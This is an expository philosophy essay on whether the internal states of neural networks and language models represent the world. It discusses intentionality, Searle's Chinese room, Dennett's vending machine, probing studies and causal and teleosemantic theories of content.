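# Whether the internal states of artificial systems can represent the world

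## What it means for an internal state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Hopes, fears, names, maps and photographs are also about things. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it has no special connection with intending to act. An intention to finish an article is about something, but so is a belief or a judgement, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, warns against treating intentions as special examples.

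Researchers routinely describe the internal states of artificial neural networks as representing things, such as an edge in a picture or the subject of a sentence. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether these states are about those things in the way a belief is about something, or whether the description only reflects how people interpret the network.

### A mistaken belief

Suppose Ana believes the cup on her desk is blue, but she has misremembered it and the cup is red. The *content* of her belief is that the cup is blue. Philosophers call whatever carries that content in her brain the *vehicle*. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, describes the vehicle as the physical state or structure that bears the content, and the vehicle is what has causal effects. Egan gives the example of an adding device whose physics determines that two of its states cause a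 third. Under a suitable mapping from states to numbers, the two causes stand for 2 and 3 and their effect stands for 5.

The content of a belief determines its *truth condition*, which is what the world must be like for the belief to be true. Ana's belief is true if and only if the cup is blue. Pictures and maps can be more or less accurate, so philosophers speak of their accuracy conditions instead. Ana's belief refers to the cup, which is its *reference*. Beliefs with the same reference can differ in content. For example, the cup may also be the present that Ana's aunt sent last year, though Ana has forgotten this. She then believes that the cup on her desk is blue without believing that her aunt's present is blue, although the cup and the present are the same object. Speaks makes the same point with an example adapted from Quine, in which the creatures with hearts are exactly the creatures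 with kidneys, yet "Dolly has a heart" and "Dolly has a kidney" differ in content.

A state *misrepresents* when it represents something as being a way it is not. Ana's belief is false only because it is about this particular cup and its colour. If it had been about the blue cup in the kitchen, it would have been true. So calling a state mistaken requires some view of what it represents. For Egan, a theory that cannot assign a state a definite content also cannot specify when the state would be in error.

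Martínez's *Mental Representation* (2025) lists the possibility of error among the constraints on representation that most theorists accept. Representation must also be one-way, since Ana's belief about a cup represents the cup but the cup does not represent her belief. And it must be possible to represent distant things. Ana's belief is about the cup, even though she can see it only when light from it strikes her retina.

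### Thoughts about things that do not exist

Ana's cup exists, but people have also believed in things that don't, such as Poseidon and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Those beliefs were in some sense about something, even though their objects did not exist. Ordinary relations require the related things to exist. If one house is larger than another, both houses exist, and if a spark causes a fire, there was a spark. Franz Brentano, the philosopher who brought the medieval idea of intentionality back into use, wrote in 1911 that when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes the passage, in which Brentano wonders whether thinking of something is a relation at all and suggests the word "quasi-relational".

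Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that Brentano's earlier and more famous definition of the mental, from 1874, does not raise this puzzle, though many philosophers read it that way. In 1874, "intentional inexistence" meant that the object of a thought exists within the act of thinking, whether the thought is about Paris or Pegasus, so thoughts about things that don't exist posed no special difficulty. The difficulty arose once Brentano accepted that thoughts are about things outside the mind.

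Dennett and Haugeland argue that a belief in Poseidon is not about the idea of Poseidon, even though the idea exists and the god does not. Atheists agree that the idea exists, so believing in the idea is not the same as believing in the god. Likewise, a person who wants a two-ton diamond does not want the idea of one, because they already have the idea.

They also point out that a belief about a frog cannot turn into a belief about a house and remain the same belief, whereas a man can move from one chair to another and remain the same man. They add that it matters how one describes the object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

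On the view that Speaks sets out, the name "Zeus" has a content, but that content does not determine a reference. The puzzle is how a physical state, in a brain or a computer, could come to have such a content when no Zeus ever acted on it. The theory that a state is about whatever caused it cannot explain this case, and philosophers have proposed several more elaborate theories of what fixes content.

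### Original and derived content

Brentano held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. The second claim looks false, because words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not mental. The usual defence, as Speaks presents it, distinguishes two ways of having content. *Derived* content is content a thing has because of the content of something else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* gives the example of sentences in a book, which have meaning because writers and readers interpret them. *Original* content is not explained by the content of other things. A defender of Brentano can then claim that only minds have original content.

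Dennett and Haugeland apply the distinction to a computer. They imagine someone loading an encyclopedia into a machine and turning its index into a system for answering typed questions. Naive users might think they were corresponding with somebody. On the usual view, the system is still a tool, and its states are about things only because of what people use it for. Dennett and Haugeland find this view persuasive but say it is not an argument.

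### Information, representation, belief and consciousness

Someone who remarks that a network "knows" the cup is red might mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that some state of the network *carries information* about the cup's colour, which requires only a statistical link. On Martínez's simple definition, state A indicates condition B when P(B | A) > P(B), that is, when B is more probable given A than it is overall. Such links are everywhere. For example, the rings in a stump carry information about the tree's age, though nothing in the tree uses that information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a person's heart rate, which carries information about how excited they are.

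To *represent* the colour, a state must stand for it in a way that could be wrong. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference between representing something and carrying information about it with prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. A new wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right. Yet the states of the wearer's visual system still vary with the scene as reliably as before, so they carry just as much information. A measure of information alone therefore gives no reason to call the mistake a misrepresentation. A state can also represent something without carrying information about it. A person who hallucinates a cat represents a cat, but the hallucination carries no information about any cat in the room.

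A *belief* is a representation in which a subject takes something to be true. Someone who imagines the red cup as green represents it as green without believing that it is green. Early stages of human vision may represent edges in a scene even though the person has no beliefs about edges. Baker and colleagues find it plausible that a system could have representations in all the senses they distinguish and still lack beliefs and understanding.

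*Consciousness* is a separate question. People with blindsight have damage to the visual parts of the brain and report seeing nothing in some region of their visual field, but things in that region can still influence their behaviour. Baker and colleagues cite blindsight as a case of representation without consciousness. Evidence that a network represents red is therefore not evidence that it experiences red. A network that experiences nothing could still represent red, unless, as some philosophers hold, only consciousness can give a state content.

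### How a language model turns text into activations

Much of the current dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how these models work. An example of input to such a model is the text "The cup is red. The colour of the cup is".

1. A program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary.
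2. The model replaces each token with a *vector*, a long list of numbers. At this point the vector for "red" is the same whatever the surrounding text.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, which revise them in the light of context. The main device is *attention*. For each token *i*, the model computes a weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ and uses it to update that token's vector. Here vⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*, and the weight aᵢⱼ reflects how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". Ordinary artificial neurons then process each vector further. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the total.
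4. From the last vector in the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In the example "red" should receive a high one.
5. The program picks a token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they differ from one text to the next. Its *weights*, which determine how the activations in one layer produce those in the next, stay fixed while it runs. When researchers ask whether a model represents the cup as red, the candidate vehicle they have in mind is usually a pattern of activations at a particular layer and token.

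The weights come from training, which has two stages. In *pretraining* the model processes text, often trillions of words of it, and an algorithm compares its predictions with the tokens that came next. The standard penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *posttraining* developers train the model further on examples of good responses to prompts, and then on human rankings of its responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write a chain of reasoning before they answer.

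The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. That inference also leaves out posttraining.

A network that classifies images starts from the brightness values of pixels. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how the network's early layers may come to detect edges, while later layers respond to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene. The network then outputs a label such as "cup". The camera receives light from an actual cup, whereas a model trained only on text is connected to cups through what people have written about them. A robot's outputs move its body, which changes what its sensors register next, and a mistake may result in its gripper closing on empty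 air.

Skilled action does not prove that a robot represents its surroundings. Martínez describes two ways to catch a ball. A player can work out where the ball will land and go there, or can run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. The second method needs no internal state that stands for the landing point.

### What a model prints and what its states represent

When a language model prints "The cup is red", one can ask whether the sentence means that the cup is red and whether any state inside the model has that content. Millière and Buckner treat these as separate debates. A tourist reading aloud from a phrasebook can utter a meaningful sentence without having the thought it expresses. Several philosophers hold that a model's words similarly get their meaning from the human community whose language the model reproduces. Conversely, an image classifier may have states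 that represent edges and cups even though it never produces a sentence.

A conclusion about whether a model's words have meaning does not settle whether its internal states represent anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) bases its argument on the intentions that words need in order to have meaning. A speaker who uses an ambiguous word, for example, must intend one of its meanings, even if she could not put that intention into words. Even if this is right and models have no such intentions, their activations might still represent cups, because a state can represent a cup without being an intention to talk about one.

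*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's proposal that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and states of affairs outside it. The paper argues that even if the proposal is correct, it does not justify attributing mental properties to the model. The proposal does show that the debate about what a model's words mean can overlap with the debate about its internal states, since it explains the meaning of the words partly by what happens inside the model.

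### How engineers and philosophers use "representation"

Millière and Buckner observe that in machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activations that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. In the most permissive usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By this definition, every hidden layer of a working network represents the input. This usage is reasonable for engineers, who usually want to know whether one encoding is better than another. For example, the signal that leaves the retina contains information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Later stages of the visual system make the same information easy to extract. An engineer can study that improvement without deciding whether either stage is about the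 object in the philosopher's sense.

Philosophers generally ask for more. According to Millière and Buckner, theories that try to explain content in scientific terms have converged on requiring that the state reliably carry information about what it represents and that the system use that information to guide its processing and behaviour. An adequate theory must also explain how the state could be incorrect. Some writers are stricter and reserve the word "representation" for conscious, deliberate thought that is detached from any present stimulus, as in planning and imagination, which excludes the states of a language model.

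An argument can go wrong by supporting a claim in one sense of "representation" and drawing a conclusion in another. Landau and Keren find this error in the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that the internal encodings of large models grow more alike because the models are all approximating a single underlying reality. Encodings are alike in this sense when inputs that produce similar activations in one model also produce similar activations in another. Landau and Keren reply that this kind of match does not determine what the activations in either model are about, so it cannot by itself show that the models represent the structure of reality.

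## Arguments that no machine state has content of its own

Some philosophers hold that examining a network's activations could never show that the network has original content. On their view, the activations are about cups only in the way that ink on a page can be, because people read them that way. John Searle gave the best-known argument for such a view.

### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responds to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader can tell that he did not, and Schank's program could also answer such questions. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" held that a program like this literally understands the story.

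Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he chooses which characters to pass back by following an English rulebook that identifies characters only by their shape. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story, some background information and questions about the story, and the characters he passes back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

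The argument has three premises:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man in the room does not understand Chinese.

Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the program, and he extends the conclusion to all programs and to intentionality in general. In his terms, a program has only *syntax*, the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and syntax is not sufficient for *semantics*, what the symbols mean. He holds that any intentionality a computer appears to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program it and use it.

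Searle denies that anything could have intentionality solely because it runs a program, but he does not conclude that machines cannot think. He counts brains as machines, and he accepts that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would have intentionality. He considers it an empirical question whether anything other than neurons could have those powers, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

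### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. This in effect rejects the first premise, since the man could help run the program without being the thing that understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

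Some defenders respond that the man would now contain a second subsystem, which understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle objects that this subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the man knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that the only reason to think the subsystem understands Chinese is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. By that standard, he argues, his stomach might also count as understanding something, since digestion can be described as information processing.

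In his answer, Searle assumes that if a person does not understand something, no part of that person does. This assumption is doubtful when applied to representation, because early stages of Ana's vision may represent edges even though she has no beliefs about edges. Neither the good answers nor the man's ignorance settles whether the memorised system has states about hamburgers. To decide that, we would need a view about what gives a state content.

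The *robot reply* to Searle's Chinese room argument puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera supplying its input and its output moving the robot's limbs. Searle points out that people who make this reply concede that symbol manipulation is not enough by itself, since they add causal relations with the outside world. He also thinks the addition makes no difference. If he were in a room inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols might come from the camera and others might drive the motors, but he would not know this and would understand no more than before.

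This second answer is weaker than the first, because people who think that causal connections give symbols their content do not usually require whoever handles the symbols to know about those connections. Ana's optic nerve, for example, has no knowledge that it leads from an eye. But the robot reply leaves open how the symbols of a system that receives only text could connect with things at all, which is the problem of *symbol grounding*.

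Searle's argument, if it succeeds, applies to neural networks as well as to the rule-based programs of the 1970s. He considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He then replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese.

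### Whether a bit pattern means anything before someone decodes it

The same string of bits can be a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, depending on how one decodes it. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this example to argue that nothing in the string itself determines its content. Since a digital computer stores a network's activations as bits, one might conclude that the activations too have no content until somebody chooses a decoding.

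Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, published about ten years after the Chinese room, argues that nothing even counts as running a program without an observer. An engineer may let 4 volts stand for 1 and 7 volts for 0, but this is a convention. If any assignment is allowed, the wall behind Searle is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. Searle distinguishes this claim, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, from the Chinese room's claim that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax.

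Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies to Hilary Putnam's similar claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine defined by a set of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton moves from state A to state B and back to A. If we call a rock's first physical condition A, its next condition B and the one after that A again, the rock will have done what the automaton does.

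According to *Computation implementation cognition*, Chalmers objects that these labels cover only a single run. If an automaton also has a rule taking it from C to D, it would have followed that rule had it been in C. A rock implements the automaton only if the same is true of the rock, and Putnam's labels give no reason to think it is. Putnam's method still works for fairly simple automata, but not for the more complex kind that would be a plausible model of a mind.

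Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program running on a given input. He concludes that no account of what a system does can explain feelings and visual experiences. His argument requires that what a system would have done in other circumstances is irrelevant to what it experiences now. Even if this is true, what the system would have done is still relevant to representation. If a network uses a state to guide its output, the output would have been different had the state been different.

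Searle allows that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain, because a physical state has a computational role only if someone assigns it one. In Preston's reconstruction, the argument concludes that computation can never be sufficient for content, because computation depends on an observer and content does not. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, uses a similar argument against machine consciousness. He calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description", on the grounds that it takes an experiencing agent to divide continuous physical quantities into a finite set of meaningful states.

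But someone who thinks that a network's activations represent cups can appeal to physical facts rather than computational ones, such as the fact that certain voltages in a chip vary with the colour of a cup and cause the machine to print "red". A transistor switches at a certain voltage whatever anyone calls the result. Searle himself holds that causal powers of some kind produce intentionality. The JPEG example also leaves out the rest of the machine. A bit string on its own has no settled use, but the later layers of a network respond to the activations of earlier layers in a definite way, whether or not anyone reads them.

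The argument about decoding does establish the more modest point that we could know all the causes inside Egan's adding device without knowing which numbers its states stand for. The states that stand for 2, 3 and 5 could equally well stand for 4, 6 and 10, and the device would still add correctly. If the states have a definite content, something besides these causes must help to fix it, such as what the device is connected to or how it came to be built.

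### Whether only conscious states have original content

Consciousness is one candidate for what gives a state content of its own. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* contrasts bit strings, which can be decoded in many ways, with the brain state of a person who sees a red square. That state could not equally well be the experience of a green triangle, no matter how an outsider decoded it. If only experience settles content in this way, perhaps only conscious states have original content, and everything else derives its content from them.

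In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) mention theories that base representation on facts about experience that have no further explanation. They note that such theories may allow language models to represent things, but that it is difficult to say whether AI systems have the required properties. On a theory of this kind, a researcher who showed that a network carries and uses information about a cup could not yet conclude that it represents the cup, and a critic could not rule this out without showing that the network is not conscious.

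The main difficulty for the view is that people seem to have many unconscious states with content. Ana still believes her cup is blue while she thinks about lunch. People with blindsight respond to objects they report not seeing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) cites Anders Søgaard's argument that even the understanding of language can be unconscious. A defender can say that Ana's belief has content because she could bring it to mind. This reply is harder to give for the early visual processing of edges, which nobody can bring to mind. The defender may have to deny that this processing represents anything, and so reinterpret much of vision science.

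### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett accepts that the content of a machine's states is derived, but argues that the content of human thoughts is derived as well.

Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When someone inserts a coin of the right weight, thickness, diameter and material, the machine enters a state that Dennett calls Q. Because its makers and owners want it to detect US quarters, Q means that a US quarter is present, and the machine makes a mistake if a worthless metal disc puts it into Q. Suppose someone then moves the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, US mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so a vending machine could not tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the machine to detect quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, even though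 nothing inside the machine has changed, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

Most philosophers would agree with Dennett about the vending machine. He then imagines a man called Jones who travels to a planet with "schmorses", animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. Jones sees one and thinks he is looking at a horse. Many philosophers would insist that Jones has either a false belief about a horse or a true belief about a schmorse, even if nobody can tell which. For Dennett, the answer depends on what Jones's state is for, as it does with the vending machine, and if that doesn't settle the question, no further fact does. The example is also a problem for the view that consciousness fixes content, since the animal looks the same to Jones whichever belief he has.

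On Dennett's account, the function of Jones's states depends on natural selection. He asks us to imagine building a robot to protect us while we hibernate until 2401. The robot would have to find energy, avoid danger, negotiate with other robots and make plans we never foresaw. If its states still have only derived content, because we built it to serve our purposes, then human states must too, because humans evolved to preserve their genes. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) quotes Dennett's conclusion that a remembered shopping list has no more intentionality of its own than a written one.

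Nanay argues that the analogy fails because selection does not explain functions in the way that design does. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can explain why an organism has a trait at all. Elliott Sober holds that selection only eliminates organisms, and that mutation and inheritance explain the survivors' traits. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when changes accumulate over generations.

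Nanay argues that even if Neander is right, selection alone does not explain a biological trait's function the way design explains an artifact's. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because someone designed it to open them. Selection for pumping blood among Ana's ancestors explains the function of Ana's heart only if her heart is the same type of thing as their hearts. Shape cannot make them the same type, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared ancestry is not enough either, since an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share an ancestry but are different types of trait. If they are all hearts because they share a function, the explanation of function is circular. Nanay concludes that the intentionality of computers is derived in a sense in which human intentionality is not, but says this does not show that computers cannot think.

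Dennett's analogy also has a simpler problem. The vending machine's states get their content from its owners' thoughts about coins, but natural selection, as Dennett stresses, has no thoughts. Even if selection explains why human states have content, that content is still original, because it does not come from the content of anything else.

This makes Dennett's comparison more useful for defending the view that machines can have original content than for denying that people have it. If a process without thoughts can produce original content, perhaps training can too. Nanay's argument concerns a computer whose programmer decides what it is for, whereas nobody decides what each pattern of activations in a language model is for. Developers choose the data and the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was criticising, thought that an artefact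 could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when first made.

Developers' purposes guide the training of an artificial system, but that doesn't seem enough to show that its states have only borrowed content. Breeders' purposes guided the development of sheepdogs, and it would be odd to say that a sheepdog sees sheep only in a sense borrowed from its breeders.

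### Whether a next-token predictor only predicts tokens

A common argument against representation in language models also starts from training. It holds that because developers train a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does, and none of its states is about anything beyond the text. This argument commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe, because it ignores posttraining and treats the training objective as a complete account of what the system does. Someone who plays chess by post sends only moves, but it doesn't follow that she never thinks about the board.

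Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment with another board game, Othello. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. By itself, this result shows only that the activations carry information about the board, which is less than representing it, but nobody could have learned even this from reading the training objective.

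The training objective may still matter to what a state represents. On many theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and training helps determine that function. For example, a state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural helps a model predict the verb, and that function concerns only language. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's view that next-token prediction does not seem suited to giving states functions that concern the world outside the text. Mollo and Millière respond that posttraining can provide such functions, because it favours answers that meet standards such as factual accuracy.

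If both points are right, a state could begin to represent something in the world during posttraining even if its pattern of activations hardly changed. The meaning of the vending machine's state changed in Panama for a similar reason.

### Arguments from incompetence

Many critics also argue that models' mistakes show they only match patterns and understand nothing. Millière and Buckner mention that models that can solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for generations, so critics can no longer cite incompetence as a reason to deny that these systems have contentful states.

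Searle's Chinese room argument does not assume that machines lack human abilities, since Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. Havlík treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle, because networks running on ordinary computers can now recognise faces and write like people. Havlík takes this to show that such abilities are not specifically biological. That may refute some of Searle's remarks about what would be difficult for computers, but it does not refute the Chinese room argument, whose point is that a system could have the ability without the understanding. For the same reason, a machine's proof of a famous theorem does not establish that its states are about numbers.

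### Where evidence could make a difference

Experiments can most directly test the claim that a language model only predicts tokens, because researchers can look for other structure in its activations and check whether its output depends on that structure. Similar experiments can show that a network, unlike Searle's wall, is organised in a way that does not depend on how anyone labels its states.

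Experiments on a network's activations could not refute the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics, or the claim that computation exists only relative to an observer. These are claims about what meaning and computation are, and their defenders can accept any result of such experiments. Searle says we would rightly attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. So he would not count even fully humanlike behaviour as evidence of intentionality in a system already known to run a program.

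Evidence can partly test the view that content requires consciousness. With a well-supported theory of consciousness, we might learn which machines are conscious, but not whether an unconscious state can be about a cup. Dennett's comparison similarly depends on a theory that connects content with function. A network's training history can show what selected its states, but that selection gives them content only if such a theory is right.

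## Choosing a theory of what gives a state its content

Any theory of content has to explain why a state is about one thing rather than another, and how the state could be wrong. Philosophers have proposed six main kinds of theory, which they most often test with the example of a frog catching flies.

### The frog that snaps at flies and bees

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a simplified account of how a frog catches flies. Each cell in an array behind the frog's eye responds to small dark things moving in one part of the scene. When a cell's activity crosses a threshold, the frog's tongue darts to the matching location. The cells inhibit one another, so only one crosses the threshold at a time. Call the firing of one of these cells R. Flies usually cause R, but the frog will also snap at a pellet moving on the end of a wire. Suppose it also snaps at bees, which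 sting it and which it spits out.

Whether the frog mistook the bee for a fly depends on what R means. It did if R means that a fly is there, but not if R means that a fly or a bee is there. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so R correctly represents anything that seems to fool the frog. Jerry Fodor called this problem the *disjunction problem*, a disjunction being a statement with "or" in it.

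There are other difficulties besides the bee. Light from a fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern makes the cell fire, so R might be about the pattern rather than the fly. The fly is also an insect, a meal and a small, dark, moving thing, and R might mean that any of these is there. The frog is wrong about the pellet if R means that food is there, but right if R means that something small, dark and moving is there.

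### Information

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that, given certain background conditions, a state *r* carries the information that *p* if and only if P(p | r) = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his doorbell example. If only people ring doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell carries the information that someone is at the door. It would no longer carry that information if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them.

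Suppose that flies cause 90% of R's firings and bees cause the other 10%. Then P(fly | R) = 0.9 and P(fly or bee | R) = 1, so R carries the information that a fly or a bee is there, but not that a fly is there. If R's content were the information it carries, the frog could never be wrong.

The weaker definition given earlier requires only that the state make *p* more probable. Suppose a fly is within reach with probability 0.05 and a bee with probability 0.01. R raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, so it carries information about both. Choosing whichever condition R makes most probable would not single out the fly, since "a fly or a bee" is always at least as probable as "a fly".

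The strongest correlation does not identify a state's content either. Shea points out that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states. Someone's belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that they have been thinking about food than that there is milk. An animal may also rely on a very weak sign of a predator because missing a predator would be fatal.

Dretske tried to explain how a state can be false by separating a learning period from what follows it. If a learner acquires a state by seeing dogs, and a fox triggers it after the learning period, the state is false. Fodor replied that there is no clear point at which learning ends. He also argued that a fox seen during training would have triggered the state too, so the learner might just as well have learned "dog or fox". Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" doesn't solve the problem,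 because the teacher's thoughts would then supply the content that the theory was supposed to explain.

Almost any machine with a sensor has states that carry information in the weaker sense, so information is unlikely to be all there is to content, though it may be part of it.

### Fodor's causal theory

Fodor's own theory separates the causes that fix content from the causes of error by asking which depend on which. A fox in poor light can make someone think of a dog. Fodor held that foxes have this effect only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still make people think of dogs even if foxes never did. He called this *asymmetric dependence*. Adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the conditions for R to mean "fly" are:

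1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. If anything other than a fly causes R, its doing so depends on flies causing R, and flies causing R does not depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and is not just a result of what happened earlier.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean "food".

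The theory works fairly well for some human thoughts. If someone asks what kind of animal Fido is, you may think of a dog even though there is no dog in the room. The question has this effect only because that thought is connected to dogs, so the thought is about dogs and not about questions.

The theory works less well for the frog. If flies came to look different, bees would still trigger R. So the connection between bees and R does not depend on the connection between flies and R, and the second condition fails. The pattern on the frog's retina fits the conditions better. Flies and bees cause R only by producing that pattern, and the pattern would cause R whether or not flies produced it. The theory therefore seems to imply that R is about the pattern on the retina, and that the frog is never mistaken.

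Critics have also asked why the dependence should exist. R is a physical event, and an electrode could cause it whether or not flies could. If foxes can trigger a certain brain state only because dogs can, a likely explanation is that the state already means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs. In that case the dependence cannot also give the state its meaning.

A machine satisfies Fodor's conditions only if its errors depend on its correct responses and not the reverse. Neural networks face a version of the electrode problem, because an engineer can set their activations to any value directly, much as an electrode can trigger a brain state without its usual cause.

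### Functions fixed by selection

A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it can no longer pump. Likewise, if R has the function of indicating flies, it could fail to do so, and the failure would be an error. *Teleosemantic* theories explain content in terms of such functions. On the usual account, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help animals survive, so making it isn't the heart's function.

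Ruth Millikan gave the first full version of such a theory in 1984. She starts from whatever uses the representation, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. R's consumer is the frog's system for catching prey. To find a state's content, Millikan asks what such states had to correspond to when they helped selection favour the consumer's ancestors. Snapping fed frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so R means that there is frog food there, and it is mistaken when the bee or the pellet triggers it. The frogs also needed air and gravity, but Millikan counts only conditions that vary along with the representation.

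Fodor objected that if flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, natural selection could not favour detecting one over detecting the other. The standard reply is that selection is a causal process, and being dark never nourished a frog. But frogs got their food by responding to small dark moving things, so that response also helped cause the selection.

Karen Neander disagrees with Millikan about R's content. She argues that natural selection can favour a visual system only for sensitivities it has, and the frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value. On her view, R means that something small, dark and moving is there. The frog is therefore not mistaken about the bee, but frogs can still make mistakes, as when some brain-damaged frogs try to catch an experimenter's hand.

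A story by Paul Pietroski brings out the same disagreement. Creatures called kimus acquire a mutation that lets them see red. They enjoy the colour, so they climb a hill each morning to look at it, and this keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that the state kimus are in when they see red represents fewer snorfs in that direction. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red, since the kimus would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorfs. Millikan accepts the implication and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

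Shea's version of the theory broadens the idea of function. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- Producing it helped earlier systems of the type to evolve, or the system learned to produce it because of its effects, or it helped the organism survive, or someone designed the system to produce it.

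On Shea's theory, a state represents a condition if the correlation between them directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The correlation between R and small dark things explains how frogs feed only if we add that small dark things are usually food. The correlation between R and flies explains it without that addition. Shea concludes that R represents something "flyish", and accepts that there is no basis for choosing between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", though the frog was wrong about the bee on either reading.

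Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that the frog exploits all of these correlations equally and that the more direct explanation is only more convenient for us. Shea holds that facts about what explains what are objective. If Egan is right, whether the frog made a mistake depends partly on our purposes. Someone studying how the frog feeds has reason to say that R represents food, while someone studying its visual system has reason to say that it represents a small dark moving thing.

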